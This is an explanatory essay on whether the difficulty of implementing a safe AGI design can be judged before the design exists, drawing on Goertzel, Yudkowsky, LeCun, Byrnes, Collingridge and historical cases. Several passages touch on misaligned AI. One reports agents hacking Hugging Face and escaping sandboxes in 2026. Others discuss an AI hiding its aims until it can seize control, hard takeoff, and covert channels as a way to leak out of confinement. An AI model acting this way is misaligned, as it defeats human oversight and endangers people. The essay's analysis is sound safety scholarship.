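# Can the difficulty of implementing a safe AGI design be analysed before the design exists?

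## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Writers on AI safety disagree about whether the difficulty of implementing a safe AGI design can be usefully analysed before the design exists. Some see little point in trying, either because they think nobody can know anything until there is a system to examine or because they think finding the design is the real problem. Others think that outcomes depend on whether a safe design can compete, what incentives developers have and who controls the result, and they want researchers to examine these questions early.

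A safe design is a specification of an AGI, or of a way to train one, that developers could follow without causing a catastrophe. Implementation is everything needed to get from that specification to a good outcome: building the system correctly and in time, getting developers to use the design instead of less safe ones, and settling who controls the system. A laboratory with a flawless specification could still misread it, run out of time, or build the system correctly for an owner with terrible aims, and a competitor could still release a cheaper and more dangerous system.

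### Four steps to a good outcome

The path to a good outcome has four steps. Someone finds a safe design (D). Developers build it correctly and in time (B). The developers who matter adopt it (A). The people who control the finished system use it well (C). The chance of getting through all four is

P(D) × P(B given D) × P(A given D and B) × P(C given D, B and A)

where each probability after the first assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. The product leaves out luck, such as an unsafe design that happens to do no harm, and it leaves out a world that decides not to build AGI at all. It measures only the route that runs through a safe design.

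Time matters to B because of lead time, which is how far a developer is ahead of its nearest rival, and so how long it can spend on safety before being overtaken. Adoption, the third step, means that developers choose the safe design over a less safe one. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, observes that a small number of private companies at present make many of the important decisions about the most advanced AI, including what to build, how quickly and with what safeguards. Their choice will depend partly on the safe design's competitiveness, meaning how well it compares with rival designs in performance, cost and date of arrival. Any extra cost, delay or loss of performance that comes with safety is called the "alignment tax". The last step depends on control arrangements, which are the rules and facts that determine who decides what a system is for and who may change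 or stop it.

Some invented numbers show how the steps combine. Let D be 0.5, B 0.6, A 0.4 and C 0.7. The product is 0.084, or about one chance in twelve. Raising D to 0.8 increases it to 0.134, while raising A to 0.8 increases it to 0.168. The change in A helps more mainly because it is an increase of 0.4 rather than 0.3; adding 0.1 to either would bring nearly the same benefit. Raising D to 1 also gives 0.168, so with these numbers guaranteeing a safe design does no more good than doubling the probability of adoption. The calculation doesn't show which of the two would be easier to achieve.

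The steps also depend on each other. Fewer developers will adopt an expensive design, so the kind of design that researchers find in D changes the odds in A. Suppose extra research raises D from 0.5 to 0.8, but every design it adds is expensive and has only a 0.2 chance of adoption. The product then rises to 0.109 instead of 0.134, so nearly half of the expected gain is lost. A design that takes years to build correctly would similarly lower B by using up the lead time.

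The philosopher Joe Carlsmith also split AI risk in this way, breaking the path to catastrophe into six conditional steps. *AI Probability Trees* lists his probabilities: 65% that advanced AI of the relevant kind becomes possible by 2070, 80% that there are incentives to build it, 40% that aligned systems are much harder to build than ones that merely seem aligned, 65% for trillion-dollar damage, 40% for permanent human disempowerment, and 95% that this disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. Multiplied together, they give about 5%. Carlsmith no longer fully endorses these figures.

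Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, has criticised the habit of forecasting an event by multiplying the probabilities of its stages, which he calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". One of his examples is the forecaster Nate Silver, who named six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the 2016 Republican nomination and gave each of them 50%. That implies a chance below 2%, and Trump won. A candidate who survives four stages has shown a strength that bears on the fifth, so the later probabilities should have been higher than the earlier ones. Forecasters are also tempted never to go above 0.8 or so on any single step, and ten steps at 0.8 come to 0.11 whatever the subject. The blog post *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* defends the method because it makes forecasters think the steps through, and points out that businesses use it with fair success to estimate what share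 of their visitors will become customers. But a business can check each rate against past customers, and there is no such record for AGI, so the defence supports using the method to think through the steps more than it supports trusting the final number.

So 0.084 is unreliable as a forecast, but splitting the probability into steps is useful because it shows where two people disagree. Someone who puts D at 0.05 and the other steps near 1 has good reason to work only on finding a design, because even perfect implementation could not raise the product above 0.05. Someone who thinks a safe design is likely but its adoption is unlikely has equally good reason to work on adoption instead.

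### What would make an analysis useful

An analysis of how hard a safe AGI design will be to implement can be correct without being useful. To be useful here, it must be more accurate than guessing, and its result must be able to change a decision that someone has to make before the design exists. Someone who could decide later could wait and examine the design itself.

Doing better than guessing is a low standard. Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy group, holds that neither expertise in AI nor forecasting methods give reliable predictions about it, and recommends adding scenario planning, in which strategists compare their options across several possible futures. Even if that is right, an unreliable forecast can be better than a guess, and a funder choosing between two research programmes may only need to know which would lead to the design that is harder to implement, without knowing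 how hard either would be.

One way to do better than guess about a system that nobody has built is to study an idealised model. This is a mathematical description of an agent, which researchers examine for its general properties and do not mean to build. Another is to analyse a stand-in design, an existing or near-term kind of system, as if AGI will resemble it. A third is to study people instead of the machine. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, describe experiments in which present-day participants respond to simulated future technologies. While fully autonomous cars were still in testing, people around the world made over 40 million decisions in their Moral Machine experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The researchers credit this line of work with informing policy recommendations and later legislation.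 They also concede that the findings have no real-world counterpart yet and may never have one.

The other two tests, which are easier to overlook, are whether the finding would change a decision and whether that decision must be made before the design exists. Suppose an analyst shows that a safe design will cost between 10% and 30% more than its rivals. If a government would pass the same law at zero, 10% or 30%, even a sound finding makes no difference. If the finding affects only how many engineers should inspect the finished system, the analysis can be done later. But it is needed now if the decision is whether to spend the next five years on a kind of design that could only ever be expensive, because those years will have been spent by the time the design exists.

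Two objections are often made together, though either can be true without the other. The first, "We cannot know the details", concerns the first test because it denies that analysis beats guessing. A record of early predictions that came true or failed would count for or against it. The second, "The details do not matter yet", concerns choices, and can be checked by listing the decisions people are making now and asking which of them the details would change. Nobody may be able to say who will control the first AGI, even though much of what is being decided today depends on it. An engineer might estimate a future system's electricity bill quite well and find that it affects no present decision. Ignorance alone therefore doesn't justify leaving a question for later, since ignorance about something that matters now is usually a reason to hedge.

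### Collingridge's dilemma

Technology policy has long faced a conflict between acting early and knowing enough. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the standard statement of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology early in its life, before they know what its effects will be, but by the time they know, change is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example, which Croy (1996) retells in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, was the car. In 1908 its design and use would have been easy to alter, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Today the harms are plain, but so much else depends on the car that changing it means changing many other things too, a condition Collingridge called entrenchment.

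Collingridge did not think the dilemma insurmountable, as Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) point out in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, although it can seem to prove that early analysis is hopeless. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, review the remedies he proposed in his 1980 book, which include keeping several technical options open, preferring technologies whose performance suffers little from a mistake, and choosing low fixed costs when nobody knows what a correction would cost. These remedies favour decisions that people can reverse quickly and cheaply when they cannot predict the outcome.

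Croy found a gap in this advice. Flexibility costs money, and early on that cost is at least as hard to measure as the harms, so a developer still needs some prediction to decide how much flexibility to pay for. Croy's answer was that prediction is a matter of degree. Forecasters in 1990 could say far more about the electric car than anyone in 1908 could have said about the car.

The legal scholar Edward Parson reached a compatible view in *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016), based on the record of environmental and safety regulation. Regulators did well when a technology was new but the way it caused harm was familiar. They struggled with newly discovered mechanisms of harm, with risks that depend on how people respond to an invention, and with loosely defined technologies, among which he counted AI. This is discouraging for the early study of AGI, because its adoption and control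 depend almost wholly on how people respond. Parson added that lagging rules which later catch up with a technology are good enough only if the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible. An AGI catastrophe might be both, and regulators could not then correct the most important mistake after it appeared.

It is also unclear where AI now stands in Collingridge's sequence. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, complain that Collingridge was never very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. That vagueness matters here because the AI industry and a safe AGI design are at different stages. According to *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026), AI is already so widely used that the practical discussion has moved on to how to live with it, but a safe design for AGI does not yet exist. A rule about who may build what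 can therefore look premature to someone thinking about the design and nearly too late to someone thinking about the companies.

### Three positions and five points of dispute

The first position is that the analysis should wait until there is a system to study. In a 2010 essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Ben Goertzel, who has spent much of his career trying to build AGI, proposed building early-stage AGIs, studying their ethics along with their cognition, and developing theory and experiment together. Humanity would then choose its next step "based on far better knowledge than we have right now".

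Proponents of the other two positions debated each other in May 2003. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, published a *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*. SIAI was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the non-profit where Yudkowsky worked. Hibbard argued that corporations and governments, not their researchers, would set the values of the largest AIs, so safety needed a public movement and regulation. Yudkowsky (2003) replied within a day that fair strategies for using a working model of friendly AI are not that hard to come up with, whereas "Coming up with an FAI model that works is very hard." Yudkowsky therefore places the difficulty in D, while Hibbard places much of it in A and C and wants people to work on them at once. Hibbard also predicted, correctly so far, that the most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers belonging to wealthy organisations.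 One correct prediction is weak evidence for his method, but he made it without a design to examine.

The three positions part on five points:

1. Whether findings from idealised models and stand-in designs carry over to the real system.
2. Whether anyone can estimate the cost of a safe design in advance.
3. Whether developers' incentives are predictable.
4. Who will control the system, and whether that depends on the design.
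5. Whether the implementation work can wait for the period when developers are building AGI-level systems, which would make it late-stage safety work, or what the researcher Steven Byrnes calls "endgame safety".

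## The case for waiting until there is a system to study

People who want to wait argue that engineers could build an AGI in many ways, and each would fail differently, so an analyst who picks one today will probably study the wrong one. This is a better argument than the claim that nobody can know anything about the future. Once a system exists, the same analyst can run it, break it and compare its behaviour with a theory, and so learn far more from each year of work. If the first systems are weak, their failures will also do little harm. On this view, someone who wants AGI to be safe should help to build the first crude versions, or do something else until they exist.

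This argument can be strong, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a year of analysis done now has a 10% chance of applying to the design developers eventually use, and a year of work with a real system teaches five times as much as a year of analysis that does apply. An early year is then worth 0.1 ÷ 5, or one fiftieth, of a later one. But this calculation assumes that the later years will be available. If the problem takes six years to solve even with a system to study, and a dangerous system arrives two years after the first informative one, the people who waited will run out of time. The case for waiting therefore depends on gradual progress towards AGI as well as ignorance about the design.

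### Goertzel's answer to the Singularity Institute

In 2010, Ben Goertzel argued for a gradual path, against the Singularity Institute (SIAI), which had helped to fund his open-source AGI project, OpenCog, and where he had held the title of director of research. In an essay that IEET published, he attacked what he called SIAI's "Scary Idea", the claim that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design, or something close to one, will very probably end the human race. He complained that nobody had set out the argument clearly, so he reconstructed it from four premises and agreed that the conclusion made sense for anyone who accepted them.

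The first premise is that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people. Goertzel found this reasonably plausible, though he wasn't convinced. The second is that human values are so fragile that an AGI with a roughly human-like version of them would soon lose all respect for humans. He doubted this because values have changed throughout history and he thought them fairly robust. The third premise concerns a "hard takeoff", in which an AGI repeatedly improves itself and becomes vastly more intelligent before anyone can intervene. Goertzel considered this possible but very unlikely until some system had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent person, and he expected progress to that level to be fairly gradual. The fourth is that a hard takeoff would probably end badly if it began from a design that isn't provably safe. He had no strong opinion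 on this, but suspected that the odds depend on features of AGI that researchers would identify by experimenting with early systems.

His view of takeoff matters most. If progress is gradual, researchers can safely build the artificial toddlers and robot maids that he wanted to study. SIAI's supporters feared that one of those early systems would take off first. Experiments can't settle this beforehand, because the two sides disagree about whether running them is safe.

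Goertzel also doubted that anyone could build a provably safe AGI. A proof about an abstract computer applies to a real one only under assumptions about physics, which physicists may revise, and nobody knows how to turn "safe" into a precise mathematical goal. He thought that GOLEM, a design of his own, might lead to a provably safe AGI, but it would need far too much computing power. He strongly suspected that any highly intelligent system with realistic resources would have to be somewhat unpredictable. He reached this conclusion about what a safe design would require partly through theory, without an AGI to examine. If he was right, researchers should not spend a decade looking for proofs, so his essay against relying on theory is an example of early analysis that could change a decision.

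Two years later Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, proposed that AGI software and ethical theory should advance together, slowly enough for researchers to revise the theory after each gain in intelligence. They recommended starting soon because, they argued, the same ideas would produce slower progress on the computers of 2012 than on those of ten or twenty years later, leaving more time to think. They saw no danger in 2012 that practical work would outrun the ethics, but they worried that better tools and hardware would later let developers with little interest in ethics rush ahead.

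However, an early start may also bring the period of rapid progress closer, because it gives everyone else more ideas to use when better hardware arrives. It is also unclear who would keep development slow. Goertzel and Pitt considered a world government, which they thought neither near nor attractive, and an "AGI Nanny", a system with the power to police humanity and stop anyone from building more advanced machines too soon. The Nanny would itself be an AGI, so someone would have to make it safe first. They also conceded that research on their nine proposals could proceed "in large part separately from any particular AGI design". They wanted experiments alongside the theory, which is a much weaker demand than asking theorists to wait.

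### What programmers know about checking programs

Some programmers distrust theory about a system that doesn't exist yet because of how they work. They argue that developers can only make reliable software by designing, coding and checking it together, since each activity exposes mistakes in the others. Developers work out why a program does what they want while they are writing it.

One defence of this view starts from Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a property that some programs have and others lack. If "friendly to humans" is such a property, no test can correctly sort all possible AIs into safe and unsafe ones. Programmers get round this limit every day by building programs they understand instead of starting with arbitrary ones.

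The argument counts against trying to solve AI safety by thought alone, which its proponents compare to expecting Charles Babbage and Ada Lovelace, 19th-century computing pioneers, to deduce the security flaws of modern chips. It counts equally against training an enormous neural network and then working out whether it is safe. The second approach is much closer to how companies make today's leading models, so anyone who accepts the argument has reason to object to current practice as well as to early theory.

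Critics reply that mathematicians understood Euclid's algorithm, which is about 2,300 years old, long before there were computers. The algorithm finds the largest whole number that divides two others. It divides the larger number by the smaller, then repeats with the smaller number and the remainder until the remainder is zero. For 48 and 18 the remainders are 12, 6 and 0, so the answer is 6, the last remainder before zero. The method works because any number that divides both 48 and 18 must also divide the remainder, 48 − 2 × 18 = 12, and it must stop because the remainders keep shrinking. This proof doesn't depend on the machine that runs the algorithm.

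Some programs can be verified without being implemented, as Euclid's algorithm shows. But that algorithm is very short and has an exact goal. An AGI would be long and complex, and Goertzel objected that "safe" has no exact definition. It is also unclear whether proofs about idealised agents apply to real ones.

Critics also object that a failed version of an accounting program wastes time, while a failed AGI might kill people. One critic illustrated the risk with invented odds. A plan that relies on theory has a 1% chance of working and harms nobody before it is complete. A plan that relies on building has a 10% chance of working if developers can complete it, but a 95% chance of killing everyone first, so its overall chance is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%. The defender of the software argument answered that theory alone has no chance. Both sides agreed that nobody should build full AGIs as practice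 runs, and that solving the problem will require writing a great deal of code closely related to AI. Researchers can do such work on weaker systems before AGI exists.

### Will the answer be obvious later?

Dileep George, an AI researcher at Google DeepMind who co-founded the AI company Vicarious, suggested in a May 2024 podcast interview, The Trajectory's *Dileep George* (2024), that AI will develop gradually and that people will notice the problems it causes and adapt. Steven Byrnes replied to him that July. The two agree on a good deal, since both expect AGI to come from a learning algorithm like the human cortex's and not from large language models.

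One view that Byrnes thought someone in George's position might hold is that nobody yet knows how to give an AGI good motives, but "maybe it will be obvious when we learn more" about its algorithms. Byrnes thought this a reasonable guess but rejected it for two reasons. Researchers already know enough about the brain to make progress on the problem. And George's research will hardly help, because he studies the cortex, which learns how the world works, whereas the drives that make people enjoy food or seek out friends come mainly from the hypothalamus and brainstem. Scientists could describe the cortex completely and still not know how to make an AGI care about anyone. Byrnes gave the example of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns games by pursuing rewards. If its reward is always zero, it will act at random for ever and will not become kind on its own.

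Byrnes's reply is hard for advocates of waiting to answer, because he can grant that knowledge will keep growing and still deny that the right knowledge will come by default. He says his neuroscience applies only to brain-like AGI, and the most capable systems of 2026 are built around language models. But people who expect AGI to come from language models face the same question of whether the work that makes these models more capable also teaches anyone how to control them.

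Byrnes also doubted that gradual progress would leave much time. He argued that the important period is between when an algorithm starts causing new problems that everyone can see and when it can escape human control for good. He thought this period might last a couple of years, or not exist at all. Danger can also grow without visible trouble growing, since an AI planning to seize control would have reason to wait until it expected to succeed. And having a system to experiment on doesn't guarantee a quick answer, just as having plenty of patients to study hasn't stopped cancer from being a hard problem.

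George's expectation has held up in one respect, since visible problems have come before any catastrophe. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) describes a string of such incidents, including one in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. But these incidents cannot show how a system that hid its aims would behave, which was Byrnes's worry.

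### LeCun and the turbojet

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is the best-known advocate of waiting. Fortune reported in June 2023 that he compared worrying about AI to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. He has also written that until there is a "semi credible design", people are discussing the sex of angels. In an interview with Time (*Yann LeCun*), he said that airliners became very safe through decades of fine tuning and careful engineering.

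His view had changed little by 2026. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he told Google's James Manyika that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, but that researchers need a few conceptual breakthroughs first. At an event in Seoul on 12 October, which Park Ji-eun (2026) covered for the Korean news site iNews24, he argued that AI advances gradually in many fields, so an all-powerful system cannot suddenly appear and rule humanity. He told Forlini that the year's rogue agents had done exactly what people asked of them. He said the sandboxes, the isolated test environments meant to contain the agents, were "leaky and horribly designed", and he called the incidents "totally preventable".

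If they were preventable, people knew how to prevent them before the agents existed, and that knowledge was worth having early. LeCun also reasons about the safety of machines he has yet to build. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a talk in which he calls for systems that are "controllable and safe by design", which he contrasts with language model developers' reliance on fine-tuning. So he accepts that a design can be worth analysing before anyone builds it, and he thinks his own design is the one to analyse.

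In 2023, Byrnes analysed the difficulty of making LeCun's proposed AI design safe before anyone had built it. The design includes an "intrinsic cost" module, a fixed component that scores how good or bad a situation is for the AI and so determines what it wants. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes objected that LeCun gave only a few sentences to making that module produce concern for people, and that an AI built on those sentences would probably pursue its own interests with callous disregard for human welfare. Byrnes compared the plan to engineering a new intelligent species, and argued that whether the species will care about humans should not be treated as a detail to fill in later, because the problem might take longer than all the rest of the work or might have no solution. Whether or not Byrnes is right about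 the module, the design's supporters can respond to the objection before building anything, and their answer bears on what they should work on next.

### The record of other technologies

Each side of this debate chooses its own historical comparisons, and a handful of chosen cases can't show how often early analysis succeeds. Measuring that would require a record of all such attempts to analyse machines that didn't yet exist, including forgotten work that came to nothing. A single success can still refute the claim that early analysis never works, and its details may suggest why it worked.

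LeCun's turbojet example supports his argument less well than he supposes. The British engineer Alan Griffith published a theory of turbine design in 1926, and Frank Whittle applied for a patent on a turbojet in January 1930, seven years before he ran one. But nobody could have learned from their work how to keep a jet airliner from breaking up. The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952, and in 1954 two Comets broke up in the air, killing 56 people. Investigators blamed metal fatigue, the cracking of metal under repeated stress. Engineers had studied fatigue for about a century, and de Havilland had tested for it, but the company misjudged the danger because it tested a fuselage section that earlier pressure tests had toughened.

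The Wright brothers identified control as the main unsolved problem of flight before they had an engine, so they spent three years on gliders and wind-tunnel tests. AGI may resemble the Comet airliner in having faults that appear only in use. But a plane crash kills a limited number of people, and afterwards investigators can examine the wreckage and regulators can ground the fleet. An AGI catastrophe might leave no such chance to learn.

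The theory of spaceflight was far more complete before the first satellite. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation for the speed that a rocket can gain:

Δv = v × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here v is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the rocket's mass with full tanks and m₁ its mass with empty ones. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, allowing for gravity and air resistance, and the exhaust of a kerosene engine leaves at about 3. The full rocket must then weigh about 23 times as much as the empty one, so propellant makes up 96% of it. Such a rocket is very hard to build in one piece, so engineers use stages and drop the empty ones on the way up. The theory shaped real rockets, including the one that launched Sputnik in 1957. It did not reveal the radiation belts around the Earth, which scientists discovered with satellites the following year.

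Some analysts also tried to predict the political effects of satellites. In 1946 Project RAND, a research group working for the US military, predicted that the first satellite would affect the world as much as the atomic bomb had. The US government did little in response, and Sputnik shocked the country eleven years later. In 1950 another RAND analyst, Paul Kecskemeti, asked how the Soviet Union would react to satellites above its territory, and suggested starting with a harmless experimental one. In 1955 the US National Security Council approved a scientific satellite, partly to establish the right of satellites to pass over other countries. AGI has no equivalent of Tsiolkovsky's equation, but RAND's political forecasts required only a rough idea of what a satellite would do. They are a closer match for questions about who will adopt and control AGI.

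A third case comes from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether such a bomb might start a fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air and burn up the atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon calculated that it would not, and in 1946 Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up a fuller calculation. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that the hot gas would radiate away. Even under assumptions that favoured ignition, the losses were always larger. The answer mattered to the decision to test a bomb, and nobody could have obtained it safely by experiment.

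Teller's question of whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere resembles the AGI case in the scale of the feared disaster, but it concerned ordinary air and a few physical processes, so a calculation could cover the worst case. Even then, physicists could overlook something. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because a form of lithium they had treated as inert took part in the reaction.

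The 1975 conference at Asilomar in California is a weaker example of foresight, because by then biologists could already join DNA from different organisms, though they did not yet know whether the resulting microbes would be dangerous. Paul Berg had earlier postponed an experiment that would have put genes from a tumour virus into gut bacteria, and in 1974 he and other scientists called for a pause on some kinds of work. At Asilomar about 140 people agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment, and some experiments remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years, when the feared accidents had not happened. So the early assessment of the risks changed decisions, though it overestimated the danger. The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda. Like AI developers,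 the biologists were judging risks in their own field. But many of them depended on public grants, so a government agency could enforce rules on them far more easily than on rich private companies.

Babbage and Lovelace could not have deduced Meltdown and Spectre, the security flaws that researchers disclosed in 2018. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early. When a guess is wrong, the processor discards the result, but traces remain in its fast memory, and an attacker can work out secrets by timing that memory's responses. The computer scientist Butler Lampson had described the general danger in a 1973 paper on the "confinement problem" of stopping a program from leaking the data it works on. He pointed out that a program with no permission to send messages can still signal to another program by changing how fast the machine runs.

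Lampson identified this kind of leak 45 years early, though not the particular flaw. In the 1980s the US Defense Department required the makers of its most trusted systems to search for such hidden channels, while the makers of ordinary processors continued to prioritize speed. This case is the most relevant to AI, because developers now try to confine AI agents in sandboxes. If LeCun is right about the incidents of 2026, the developers lacked care more than knowledge.

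### Post-quantum cryptography

Cryptographers have gone furthest in preparing for a machine that nobody has built. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break most of the public-key cryptography that now protects the internet. The US standards agency, NIST, asked for replacements in 2016 and published the first three standards in August 2024. Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, rely on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

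The cryptographer Michele Mosca explained the hurry with an inequality. Let x be the number of years for which data must stay secret, y the number of years it will take to replace the old cryptography, and z the number of years until a quantum computer can break it. If

x + y > z

then some data are already at risk, because a spy can record encrypted messages today and read them later. With ten years of secrecy and eight years for the replacement, a quantum computer 17 years away is already too close. Nobody needs to know z exactly to use this rule, and nobody needs a quantum computer to estimate x and y.

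Some of the early work was badly wrong. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru took about an hour on a single processor core to break SIKE, a candidate that had reached the fourth round of NIST's process. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described a new attack on HAWK, a candidate for digital signatures. Researchers had found it with the company's Claude Mythos Preview model. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attack cut the work needed to recover a key for the smallest version from an estimated 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million, but the two larger versions remained impractical to attack. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme within a day of the announcement. NIST had not yet adopted either scheme as a standard, and its long public contest is meant to find such failures before it does.

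An AI-found attack announced in November 2026 came closer to the standards themselves. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of outside cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), describes a quantum algorithm that solves some problems about structured lattices in "quasi-polynomial" time. Its running time grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential. In a simple example, a problem of size 1,024 would take 2¹⁰⁰ steps instead of 2¹⁰²⁴. Against the standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, however, the real attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. The panel expects improvements soon and cannot say whether they will threaten the standards. NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in the standards.

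CIRG advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards. It also recommended combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, building systems in which engineers can quickly replace a scheme, and standardising a wider variety of designs even if that loses some efficiency. These further recommendations resemble Collingridge's remedies for ignorance.

The new standards have also proved useful against a threat NIST didn't write them for. In February 2023, someone on a post-quantum cryptography forum asked what AI might do to the new schemes. Westerbaan (2023), in *Hypothetical scenario; Post AI cryptography?*, replied that even future AI would make no difference if no much faster way to solve a problem exists, though he admitted that cryptographers had misjudged whether one exists before. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers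 testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. The two companies said this was no immediate threat to the public, but they moved their own switch to post-quantum systems forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's new standards, which rest on different mathematics. If cryptographers had waited for a quantum computer to study, there would have been no finished standards to switch to.

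By 1994 physicists had an exact mathematical model of a quantum computer, and cryptographers could state precisely what an attacker must not be able to do. AGI researchers have no equivalent of either. Even with these advantages, nobody has proved that the lattice problems behind ML-KEM are hard, and confidence in their hardness still comes largely from years of failed attacks. A safe AGI design could not have that kind of evidence before there was something to attack. It would also protect people only if the builders of AGI used it, whereas a bank can install ML-KEM whoever builds the first large quantum computer.

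## The case for finding a safe design first and leaving the rest

Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Singularity Institute believed that theorists could work out what makes an AGI safe before anyone built one, and that this was the hard part. They never wanted safety researchers to wait for a system they could test, but their reasoning leads to much the same advice about implementation as the case for waiting. They saw little use in thinking about what a solution would cost, who would adopt it or who would own it until someone knew what it looked like.

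Some supporters go further and hold that the future depends almost entirely on whether people first solve the engineering problem of building a superintelligent AI or that of building one that is also aligned with human interests. In their view, power, money and politics matter very little, and most people making things worse are confused rather than wicked. But which problem people solve first depends partly on who funds what and how fast rivals move, so even this version relies on assumptions about incentives.

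### Yudkowsky's objections to regulation

The institute's first long account of safe AI was Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), where "Friendly" meant that an AI benefits people and doesn't harm them. Most of the work is about how to design an AI's goals, but in a chapter on policy he argues against regulation. He expected the most advanced projects to have the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to handle safety well. He thought a committee or Congress would understand less and would enforce whichever rules sounded most plausible. He predicted that these would be unbreakable commands like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. He thought such commands were misguided, because developers have already failed if their AI stops wanting to be friendly.

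He also doubted that a correct theory would make a good law. A legislature could order programmers to write modular code, made of self-contained parts, but a programmer who doesn't grasp the idea will only write code that looks modular. Similarly, he did not believe anyone could write a law that would guarantee a friendly AI and that a court could check. He allowed that a review board might help if there were so many leading projects that at least one was less competent than the board. But the board would impose its ideas on the better projects too, so he preferred informal pressure from people who understood the theory.

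A ban seemed even less realistic to him. He thought humanity lacked the unity to give up AI, and countries that tried would hand the lead to governments or groups that cared less about safety. Meanwhile, computing power would keep growing until a lone hacker could build an AI. He would not believe that the world could turn away from computing until it had given up nuclear weapons. He recommended "selective support", which meant speeding up the technology one wants.

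Yudkowsky considered implementation in 2001, years before anyone had an AGI design. He looked at regulation, bans and competition between projects, and concluded that working on the design was the best use of effort.

### Rockets without calculus

The institute's supporters often explain their priorities with a story about a world where engineers can build aeroplanes but nobody has discovered calculus or Newton's laws. Commentators there worry about who will launch the first rocket to the Moon and whether strong winds will blow it off course. A small group of mathematicians worries instead that a rocket pointed straight at the Moon will miss, whoever launches it. They study an ideal cannonball on a perfectly round Earth with no air, and ask how fast it would have to leave the cannon to circle the Earth for ever. They don't expect anyone to travel by cannon, but anyone who knew how to reach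 the Moon would find this problem easy, so it alarms them that they can't solve it.

In the Moon analogy, it is too early to map the landing site in detail, and presumably also to set a budget. One defender of the analogy adds that the mathematicians couldn't tell whether they were four years or twenty from the mathematics they needed. They could sensibly estimate the remaining work only once they understood in principle how to reach the Moon.

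The rocket story supports starting theory early better than it supports leaving everything else until later. While nobody can aim a rocket, where it lands doesn't depend on whether a company or a government launches it. Once somebody can aim one, who launches it may matter enormously. Preparing for that could take years, so the work may need to start before anyone can aim a rocket.

The first section multiplies the chances of four steps, so doubling the chance of adoption helps as much as doubling the chance of finding a safe design, however unlikely finding one is. A low chance of finding a design is therefore not enough to justify ignoring adoption. Either adoption would also have to be likely to go well once the design existed, or progress on the design would have to be easier than progress on adoption.

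### Chess on an unlimited computer

Yudkowsky's *Unbounded analysis* gives a more exact reason for starting with theory. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued correctly that a person was hiding inside the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. He also argued that no machine could ever play chess, because each step in a calculation follows from the one before, but a chess player's next move does not follow from the position.

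In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon explained how a machine could play perfectly if it had unlimited time. Score each finished game +1 if White wins, 0 for a draw and −1 if Black wins. Then work backwards, giving each position p the value

V(p) = the highest V(p′) if White is to move, or the lowest V(p′) if Black is to move

where p′ stands for the positions that one legal move can produce. The machine always chooses the move with the best value for its side. The procedure comes to an end because the rules stop a game from going on for ever. But Shannon put the number of ways a typical game could go at about 10¹²⁰. A computer that examined a billion of them per second would need more than 10¹⁰³ years. It was 47 years before IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and programmers needed several new ideas along the way.

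Yudkowsky calls a method like Shannon's an unbounded solution because it works only with unlimited computing power. Anyone who can't solve a problem with unlimited computing power can't solve it with less, so better engineering wouldn't help them. He thinks safe AI is at this stage, since nobody knows how to write a benevolent AI even for an impossibly large computer. *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* suggests testing whether researchers could program such a computer to reliably pursue a simple goal that doesn't involve human values, such as making as much diamond as possible. If they could, they would have finished a large share of the work.

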